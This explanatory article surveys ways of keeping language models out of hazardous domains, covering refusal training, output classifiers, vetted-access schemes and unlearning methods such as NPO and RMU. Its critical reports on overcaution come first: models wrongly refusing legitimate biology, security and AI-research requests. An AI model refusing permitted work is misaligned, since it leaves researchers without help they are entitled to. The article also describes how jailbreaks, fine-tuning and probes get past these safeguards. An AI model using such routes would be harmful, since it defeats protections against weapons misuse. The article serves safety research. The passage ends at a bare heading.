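# Can capable AI models be kept from reasoning about whole domains?

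## What it means to keep a model out of a subject

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developers train it on so much text that it becomes competent in nearly every subject people write about, including a few that worry them. The virology that helps a student pass an exam can also help someone trying to build a weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder as easily as the owner. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

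Developers have tried to make models incapable in a chosen subject area, or domain, without making them worse at anything else. They have trained models to decline questions about the subject, altered models that already know it, and left it out of the training text. Whether these attempts succeed depends a good deal on what "incapable" means, and it could mean at least four things.

### How a model acquires a subject

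Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, by far the most expensive stage, they feed the model an enormous body of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Pretraining takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as radiology reports or polite answers to questions.

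All of this training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the next. Medical knowledge is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate file that a developer could delete. This is one reason it is hard to remove a subject after training.

When the model processes a sentence, its weights turn the words into internal representations, which are patterns of numerical activity in each layer that stand for features of the text. Researchers can inspect these patterns directly, often with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that they train to detect a piece of information in the model's activity, even if that information never appears in the answer.

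Many recent models also produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets a model break a problem into steps and combine facts it learned separately.

Finally, it matters who holds the weights. The company behind a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can screen users' requests, watch for abuse and replace the model when it finds a fault. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and train them further. Bengio and colleagues point out that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove and that nobody can recall the copies after release. They estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

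### Four aims that are easy to confuse

A harmless example helps here. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, could not afford to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities, so they set themselves a stand-in problem: a model that knows no medicine but is good at biology. The two subjects sit side by side. How a kidney clears a substance from the blood is biology, and how much of a drug to give a patient whose kidneys are failing is medicine. A developer might want any of the following from such a model:

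- It does not talk about medicine.
- It does not know medicine.
- Nobody can cheaply teach it medicine.
- It cannot work medicine out from what it does know.

Developers can use refusal training to make a model decline medical questions, such as one about a drug dose, but the model may still know as much about medicine as it did before. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports an intervention that cut one model's compliance with open-ended hazardous cybersecurity requests by 91.4% but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same field only from 49.32% to 48.01%. Someone who had already narrowed a problem to a few options could still have used the model to pick the right one.

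Not knowing medicine is a stronger property than refusing to answer medical questions, and it is harder to establish, because from the outside a model that withholds an answer looks much like a model that has none. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tested three methods of unlearning, which is meant to leave a trained model as if it had never learned certain material. All three suppressed the answers in the model's output, but probes could still recover them from its internal representations. A model can also lack the knowledge and still answer. One of the models that Rathi and Radford trained on text with the medicine removed described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They trained for refusal separately, afterwards.

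Making medicine hard to teach to a model is a matter of degree, because anyone with enough medical text and computing power can teach it. Researchers call regaining a lost subject through further training relearning, and they can compare how much training it takes with how much a model needs to learn the subject from nothing. A model that fails every medical exam is still poorly safeguarded if an afternoon of fine-tuning restores what it lost. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that skills they had withheld from models could be taught with a small fraction of the data that a fresh model needs, because the models had already learned part of them from the rest of their training.

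Another aim is to prevent rederivation, in which a model works out missing knowledge from what remains. Suppose a model has read no medicine but knows that the kidneys clear a certain substance, and that the substance accumulates if it isn't cleared. It has most of what it needs to conclude that a patient with failing kidneys should get less of it. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), found that related facts left in a model let it infer a fact that seemed erased, even when the model held those related facts with low confidence. Preventing rederivation conflicts with keeping the model good at biology, because the more biology it knows, the more medicine it can work out. How far general reasoning can be divided by subject is disputed.

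Which of these aims matters to a developer depends on how it releases the model. Refusals can be quite useful to a company that hosts its model, because it can add filters and monitoring around them, although users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past refusals). The company can also serve two versions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, suggest giving everyday users a model without the hazardous knowledge and giving approved virologists or security professionals the full one. Neither option works once the weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune the refusals away, so for an open-weight release or a stolen model, the most important factor is how hard the removed knowledge is to relearn. Whether a capable model can be kept out of a domain may therefore depend on the aim, and a method's success at one aim is not evidence about the others.

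### Forget sets and retain sets

Whatever the aim, a developer has to define where the subject begins and ends. Developers usually do this with two collections of material, a forget set that covers what the model should lose and a retain set that covers what it should keep. In the running example, the forget set might be clinical papers and the retain set biology papers.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task of unlearning as a single minimisation over the model's weights θ:

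minimise ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

Here D_f is the forget set and D_r the retain set. The forget term ℓ_f shrinks as the model performs worse on the forget set, and the retain term ℓ_r stays small as long as the model performs well on the retain set. The number λ, zero or greater, sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term. If λ is zero, the easiest solution may be to ruin the whole model. Data filtering involves no such minimisation, because it removes text before training starts, but it needs the same boundary between what to remove and what to keep.

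That boundary is hard to draw in practice. Li and colleagues built a biology forget set from the papers used to write their test questions, and a matching retain set from general biology papers. Their unlearning method worked better when they used general Wikipedia text as the retain set instead, because material too close to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge they were removing. After unlearning, scores on college biology held steady, but scores on introductory virology, which they would have liked to preserve, fell sharply.

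### Measuring what has gone

The most widely used test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), comes from the same work. It is a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which used the test, gives 3,668 for the released set.

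The benchmark is a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. To test whether this substitution works, Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They say a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not prove that it is dangerous, since it may know the facts and be unable to put them together into a plan.

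A more basic problem with multiple choice is that a test-taker can do well without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the total. Dropping those left a "robust" set of 868.

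Another remedy is to hide the options. In a cloze test, the researchers give the model only the question and measure the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length so that short answers gain no advantage. The model never sees the choices together, so it cannot compare them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 72% on the full biology set, 65% on the robust questions and 46% on the cloze version. Much of the apparent hazardous knowledge in the 72% score is therefore test-taking skill, or at least knowledge too weak to show without the options as a cue.

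Low scores can also mislead. Fan and colleagues applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to the same model, and both lowered its WMDP accuracy to 27% or 28%, close to guessing. They then had the model answer in its own words and used a second model to judge whether each answer contained the correct one. The original model gave the correct answer to 70% of questions, the RMU version to 16% and the NPO version to 2%. NPO's lower score partly reflects a loss of the ability to write a sensible answer to anything. In the example they give, the NPO version's output is a meaningless string repeated, and its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge was 46%, against 60% for the RMU version.

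Small models often do so poorly on exam questions that none of these tests can detect a change. For them, researchers use prediction loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over the whole text. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, and about 2.30 if it gives each one a probability of one tenth. Rathi and Radford measured the loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields, and hoped it would rise only on the medical papers. For their largest models, they added multiple-choice exams and free answers to consumer health questions, because filtering acts directly on the model's training to predict medical text, and a test of that same skill overstates how well filtering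 works.

### The chance-corrected score

Raw accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model has lost, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The chance-corrected score allows for this by asking what share of the model's advantage over guessing survives:

score = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Suppose a model scores 60% on a medical exam before an intervention and 30% after it, and guessing would score 25%. Its raw score has halved, but its advantage over guessing has fallen from 35 points to 5, so it has kept 5/35, or about 14%, of that advantage. This fraction is 1 if the model's score didn't change and 0 if the model is down to guessing.

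The correction can also make a small change look bigger. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a fall in accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% on WMDP questions as a 33% reduction. The model's advantage over random guessing did shrink by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. But because that advantage was small to begin with, the 0.4-point uncertainty in each accuracy figure could move the result by several percentage points in either direction. By the same formula, the cybersecurity model that learned to refuse kept 23.01/24.32, or about 95%, of its measurable knowledge.

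The formula also depends on a model without knowledge scoring at chance, which is doubtful for WMDP's biology questions. Suppose the invented model had lost every fact it knew and could only choose the longest answer, and that this worked as well as it does on WMDP. It would score 46%, and by the formula it would have kept 21/35, or 60%, of its former advantage. Using the robust or cloze questions reduces this error, but few published results include scores on them.

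## Training a model to refuse a subject

The simplest way to keep a model off a subject is to train it to refuse. Developers do this after pretraining, when the model has already learned the subject. The training can take very little data; *STAR-1* (2025), a project to make reasoning models safer, used about a thousand examples.

### How refusal training works

In the basic version, a developer collects requests on the unwanted subject and pairs each one with a short refusal. The developer also adds ordinary requests with ordinary answers, because a model that sees only refusals will learn to refuse everything. Fine-tuning then makes these replies more probable. For a request q and a reply made of tokens r₁ to rₙ, training lowers this quantity:

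loss = − Σₜ ln p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

This is the prediction loss from pretraining, added up over the reply alone.

Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a second model trained on people's judgements of replies. A polite refusal scores well on a question about nerve agents and badly on one about houseplants. Developers often lower the scores of replies that differ too much from what the model would have written before this stage, so that it keeps its other skills.

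No set of training examples covers every question a user might ask, so the refusals have to generalise. They can because a pretrained model represents questions about drug doses in similar ways however people phrase them, and fine-tuning can tie refusal to that shared pattern. The fit is never exact, so a model may answer a dangerous question that is too unlike the training examples and refuse a harmless one that resembles them.

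A newer variant, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in December 2024. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), it grew out of the observation that strong reasoning models answer more safely when given the developer's safety policy. Including a full policy in every conversation is cumbersome, so the developer trains the model to identify the relevant policy and reason from it without being shown the text.

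*STAR-1* built its examples this way. It sorted requests into eight categories of harm and wrote a policy for each, with an objective and rules for responding. A reasoning model then produced reasoning and a final answer for each request, and both became training material. The model that writes the reasoning can be the one being trained or a stronger teacher model.

All these versions train the model to change what it writes, without training it to forget the subject. If a model is trained to answer a question about a drug dose with "I can't help with that", any change to the weights that makes this reply more likely will lower the loss, even if the model still stores the dose. The cybersecurity model described earlier, for example, stopped complying with most hazardous requests but did nearly as well as before on a multiple-choice test. Training on written policies seems to have the same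 problem, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base model they started from. Users can sometimes get around refusals, and anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

### Screening what goes in and comes out

A company that hosts its model can add a second layer of separate models, called classifiers, that read the traffic and block what they label harmful. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what is and isn't allowed. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

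A language model without refusal training uses these rules to write thousands of requests and answers, some harmful and some harmless. The researchers then translate and rephrase them, add known kinds of attack, and mix in many innocent requests. They train two classifiers on this data. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it, estimating at every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. To cover a new danger, the developer can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

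The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets detailed answers to most questions in a subject. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But that version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of attacks it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the share of live traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic has since acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

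Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Their first change was to have one classifier read the answer together with the request, because an answer can look innocent until one sees the question. This worked better but cost more. They therefore put a cheap classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe on the main model's internal activity, which costs almost nothing because the model has already done the computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines both scores:

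final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
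|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and fairly clear. The gain in security is harder to judge, because the last row is based on one breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the row above, the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two breaches, so the two systems may be equally secure. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, with substantial effort. Such attacks can also make a model less capable. Two that Cunningham and colleagues measured cut a model's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively.

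Anthropic describes the final rate of wrongful refusals, 0.05% or one request in 2,000, as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% rate from the 2025 paper as the baseline. The first-generation system in the table wrongly refused only 0.073% of requests, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. The final system also wrongly refuses slightly more requests than the two versions before it.

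Even classifiers that work well restrict only what leaves the system, and the model can still reason about the subject. The newer design depends on this, since its probe works only if the subject still shows up in the model's internal activity. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. With its classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Mythos 5, without those classifiers, had what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

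### Legitimate work on the wrong side of the line

A refusal rate of one in 2,000 is an average across all users' requests. When a model refuses by subject, its mistaken refusals fall mainly on people who work on that subject, so a virologist may run into them all day while a novelist is hardly affected.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company widened them to most of biology and chemistry because it was no longer sure the narrow set was enough. One of its reasons was a test in which the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. That skill is useful in medicine but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. When a classifier fired, the user got an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. Anthropic said more than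 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback, though biologists would probably trigger it more often than other users.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, defined harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask about lab results and symptoms, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so the model still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development.

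Better classifiers may shrink that remainder but probably can't remove it. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A request from either project could look much like one from someone who intends harm. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

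Security work raises the same difficulty. With Fable 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic began to let ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity interventions per session fell by about 60% for users of the company's coding tool. Part of that fall came from allowing vulnerability searches, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, still go to a weaker model.

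When Fable 5 launched, users could not see its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. After AI researchers sharply criticised this, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

In the same September, Constantinides and Quick's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested six models with one question about a laboratory method for removing human cells from patient samples before sequencing the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and so did all four open-weight models. Quick, a molecular biologist who specialises in the topic, gave Opus 5's answer 75% and the best open-weight answers 85%. With one question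 and one judge, this is only a single example, as the paper acknowledges. But if freely available models answer equally well, a refusal protects nobody and sends the researcher elsewhere. The case for refusing is stronger when the hosted model is much more capable than any model people can download.

### Access for vetted users

Developers have responded with trusted-access schemes, in which they relax the safeguards for users they have vetted. This has much the same effect as the two versions that Li and colleagues suggested, but it needs only one model.

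In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders of critical software access to an early Mythos model. It also runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. In October, it divided that programme into three tiers so that security teams can apply for the level of access their work requires (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The generally available models still block most cybersecurity work. A parallel Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. Anthropic offers the newer *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations through these programmes, according to the model's product page.

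Refusals and classifiers suit this arrangement because the company can lift them for one customer and keep them for another, which it couldn't do if it had removed the knowledge from the weights. But the full capability still exists on the company's servers, where someone could steal it. The company also has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations had access, so qualified scientists elsewhere had to wait.

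### Refusing a subject the model never learned

If refusals leave the knowledge in place, a developer might want to remove the knowledge as well as train the refusals. The two may conflict, because a model may have to know a subject to recognise a question about it. Studies of toxic language give this concern some support. Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Maini and colleagues (2025), both cited by Rathi and Radford, found that models trained on text with less toxicity produced less toxicity themselves but were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests.

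Rathi and Radford tested the worry on their medical stand-in. They took models of 1.8 billion parameters, already trained to chat, and fine-tuned them to give one-sentence refusals to consumer health questions and normal answers to everyday instructions. Then they tried new questions of both kinds. The results depended on how they had filtered the pretraining text:

- Models trained with the medical words replaced by a blank marker refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
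- If the medical words stayed visible but the model was not trained to predict them, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- A model trained without the medical documents learned the distinction poorly. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

So a model can learn to decline a subject it hardly knows, and under one kind of filtering it learns this better than a model that knows the subject well. But the unfiltered model was a weak baseline. The filtered model refused about twice as often, so the unfiltered one can have refused at most about half of the health questions.

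Rathi and Radford think their result is compatible with the toxicity studies. A model trained without medicine has rarely or never had to predict medical words, so it can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic language mostly consists of ordinary words, and a model trained on clean text has seen nearly all of them in harmless sentences. It therefore can't rely on unfamiliarity and has to judge how someone is using the words, which is hard without examples. By this account, training a model to refuse dangerous virology should be more like training it to refuse medicine than toxic language, at least where virology's vocabulary is distinctive. A model that refuses the unfamiliar might also refuse questions on other subjects it has seldom seen, and testing it on everyday instructions would be unlikely to reveal this.

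Results from probes of the models' internal activity fit the explanation. The probes separated medical from non-medical words nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who had filtered out both subjects could still train the model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would find it hard to set different rules for the two.

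## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Refusals and classifiers leave knowledge of a subject in the model's weights. Unlearning is an attempt to remove that knowledge, usually by training the finished model a little further.

The surest way to get a model that never read the forget set would be to train a new one on everything else. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), uses this as the standard for exact unlearning, which requires the weights after unlearning to have the same probability distribution as weights from a fresh training run on the retained data. The standard compares distributions because training has a random element, so even two identical runs end with different weights. But a fresh run costs about as much as the first one, and for a subject as broad as virology nobody can list every document from which the model learned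 some of it, so developers settle for approximations.

### The unlearning objective

Most of these approximations minimise the sum of a forget term and a retain term described earlier:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set with its sign reversed. Developers can also use the loss on a substitute answer such as "I don't know", or a measure of the model's internal activity. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a second language model as a judge in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. Their forget loss falls when the model's answers about a chosen algorithm are readable and disclose nothing about it. A model could lower this loss by declining every question. They acknowledge that their unlearning does not guarantee full removal.

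The retain loss is usually either the prediction loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. Either way, it protects only what the retain set samples, so if the set contains no virology, the loss does little to preserve the model's knowledge of virology.

The two terms conflict because the model uses many of the same internal features for both sets, and λ sets how heavily the retain loss counts against the forget loss. Suppose a small change to the weights would lower the forget loss by 0.5 and raise the retain loss by 0.2. If λ is 1, the total falls by 0.3, so training favours the change. If λ is 5, the total rises by 0.5, so training avoids it. Roughly, raising λ reduces both forgetting and damage to what the model should retain.

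One value of λ may not suit a whole training run. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) argues that the difficulty of protecting the retain set changes during training, and that methods with a fixed λ swing back and forth without correcting themselves. Its method sets a limit on the retain loss, raises λ whenever the loss exceeds that limit, and lowers λ only slowly afterwards. In a test with four successive rounds of unlearning news articles, the model trained this way stayed stable while the strongest competing method collapsed. The benchmarks covered invented biographies, books, news articles, and copyright and privacy material, but not hazardous knowledge.

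### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training moves a model's weights down the gradient, or slope, of the prediction loss. Gradient ascent moves them up the gradient on the forget set (the text to be unlearned) to try to undo what the model learned from it. If the model gives the correct text probability p, the forget loss is ln p, which falls as p falls.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) traces the damage to the fact that ln p has no lowest value. The training push on the score of a correct token has size 1 − p, so in ordinary training it fades as the model learns the token. Gradient ascent reverses the push but keeps its size. When p is 0.9 the push is 0.1, and when p is 0.001 it is 0.999, so training pushes hardest on text that the model has already forgotten. The weights keep changing, and the model loses the rest of its knowledge too.

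Zhang and colleagues studied a failure of gradient ascent that they call catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, try to make it forget some of them, and compare it with a model that learned only the others. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then got much worse. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when the best step comes, which makes it hard for a developer to know when to stop.

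Removing knowledge of hazardous subjects can do extreme damage to a model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied gradient ascent to four models on WMDP, with and without a retain term, and both versions ruined the general abilities of three of them. The perplexity of one, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, rose by a factor of up to about 10¹¹². Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss, so the typical probability the model gave the correct token fell by the same factor. The paper did not classify the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, as ruined in this way, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose roughly 10-fold in one version and 29-fold in the other.

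### Preference-style objectives

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. They start from a common way of training chat models, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. NPO drops the better answers and treats the forget set as a collection of worse ones. Its forget loss is

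NPO loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the forget text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. This loss does have a lowest value, because the logarithm approaches ln 1 = 0 as p shrinks. The resulting push is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀ and w is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β at 1, the weight is about 0.18 when p has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 at a hundredth, so the push fades as the model forgets the text. If β is very close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and the method behaves like gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under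 gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

On TOFU, when the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only variants of NPO produced a model that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from one trained without those authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's other abilities. With larger values of λ, it also worked for 50% and 90% of the authors.

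These experiments also complicate the simple account of λ. As Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its abilities, as expected, but it also became more like the model that had never seen the authors. From 2 to 5, it became less like that model. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer while the forget term changes the facts. Preserving that form matters because a model trained without the facts would still answer sensibly, not in gibberish.

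NPO has done less well on hazardous subjects. *Fan and colleagues* found that it could lower a WMDP score to the level of guessing, but partly by making the model incoherent. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that collateral damage was the main effect of NPO and two similar methods on all four models it tested. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), NPO lowered Zephyr's score from 44.0% to 33.1% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and from 58.1% to 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. One possible reason NPO does better on TOFU than on WMDP is that models learn about TOFU's invented authors in a short fine-tuning, whereas they learn hazardous knowledge in pretraining.

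### RMU

Representation-level removal acts on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), together with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. It uses these two losses:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the list of numbers for the model's activity at one chosen layer when it reads token t, and h₀(t) is the same list for the original model. The vector u has length one, and the researchers choose its direction at random before training and keep it fixed. The constant c sets how far along u the activity should go. Double bars denote a vector's length, so each loss is a squared distance. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, with α in the role of λ.

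Training pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a single meaningless point, c·u, while keeping its activations on ordinary text where they were. The forget loss is zero once the activations reach c·u, so it cannot grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent.

The direction does not seem to matter much. An earlier version of the method steered hazardous text toward a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the activity larger, and that a random direction worked equally well. They attribute this to later layers having difficulty processing unusually large activity from an early one. They compute the loss at one layer (layer 7 in Zephyr) and adjust only that layer and the two before it.

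The table gives the original results as accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
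| Introductory virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a clear advance on the older methods that Li and colleagues tried. One of them left Zephyr's WMDP biology score at 59.5% and still cut its MMLU score to 44.7%. But RMU severely damaged knowledge close to the forget set. Zephyr kept 16% of its original margin over chance on WMDP biology, the intended target, and only 3% on introductory virology, which is harmless. The overall MMLU score barely reflects this loss because virology is only one of its many subjects.

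Li and colleagues also tried RMU on harmless subjects, and the damage to related subjects varied. After they removed economics from Zephyr, its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 27.3% on economics but only from 45.6% to 41.2% on econometrics. When they removed law, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 27.8% on law and from 71.3% to 37.0% on jurisprudence. The damage to a related subject probably depends as much on its overlap with the removed subject as on the method. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

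### Circuit breaking and linear concept erasure

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces RMU's fixed destination with a condition on direction. Activity on forget text has to end up at a right angle, or orthogonal, to what it was in the original model. The forget loss is

forget loss = average over forget tokens of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. The loss therefore starts at 1, and training rotates the activity until the loss reaches 0 and no longer changes it. The retain loss keeps activity on other text close to the original, as in RMU. On harmful text, later layers no longer receive the pattern they learned to use, so the model can become incoherent partway through a harmful answer, even if a jailbreak got it to start one.

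Orthogonality doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Suppose a fact produces the activity (3, 4) in a layer with two units. Rotating that activity by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which is orthogonal to the original, so the loss is zero. But if the same rotation is applied to the activity for every other fact, each fact still has a distinct pattern, and reversing the rotation recovers everything. Training is unlikely to produce such a uniform rotation in a real model, but the loss function allows it.

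Linear concept erasure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose researchers label tokens as medical or non-medical and compute the average activity for each group. Let d be the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length one, and let m be the overall average. They then replace each activity vector h with

h′ = h − ((h − m)·d) d

This deletes the part of h that varies along d, and afterwards the two groups have the same average. A linear probe, which can only add up the units' activity with fixed weights, can then do no better than a probe that ignores the activity and always gives the same estimate, as long as it is trained with one of the usual convex losses. This is because, if all the probe's weights start at zero, changing them can lower the loss only if some unit's activity is correlated with the label, and none is once the averages match. LEACE, a method that Belrose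 and colleagues published in 2023, finds the version of this edit that changes the activity least.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. For example, a unit's activity could be 0 for every non-medical token and either 1 or −1, equally often, for medical ones. Both groups average 0, so erasure would remove nothing, but squaring the activity would separate them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are not linear and could learn to do something similar. The guarantee also applies only at the layer where researchers make the edit, and only to text like the sample they used to compute the averages.

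A more basic limit is that the edit removes little beyond the label. After it removes the linear signal for whether a word is medical, the model's weights may still contain the right dose of a drug. To delete the dose in the same way, researchers would need labels for it, and for every other fact in the subject. If the erasure runs as an extra step between layers, anyone who has the weights can undo it by leaving that step out.

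### What later benchmarks found

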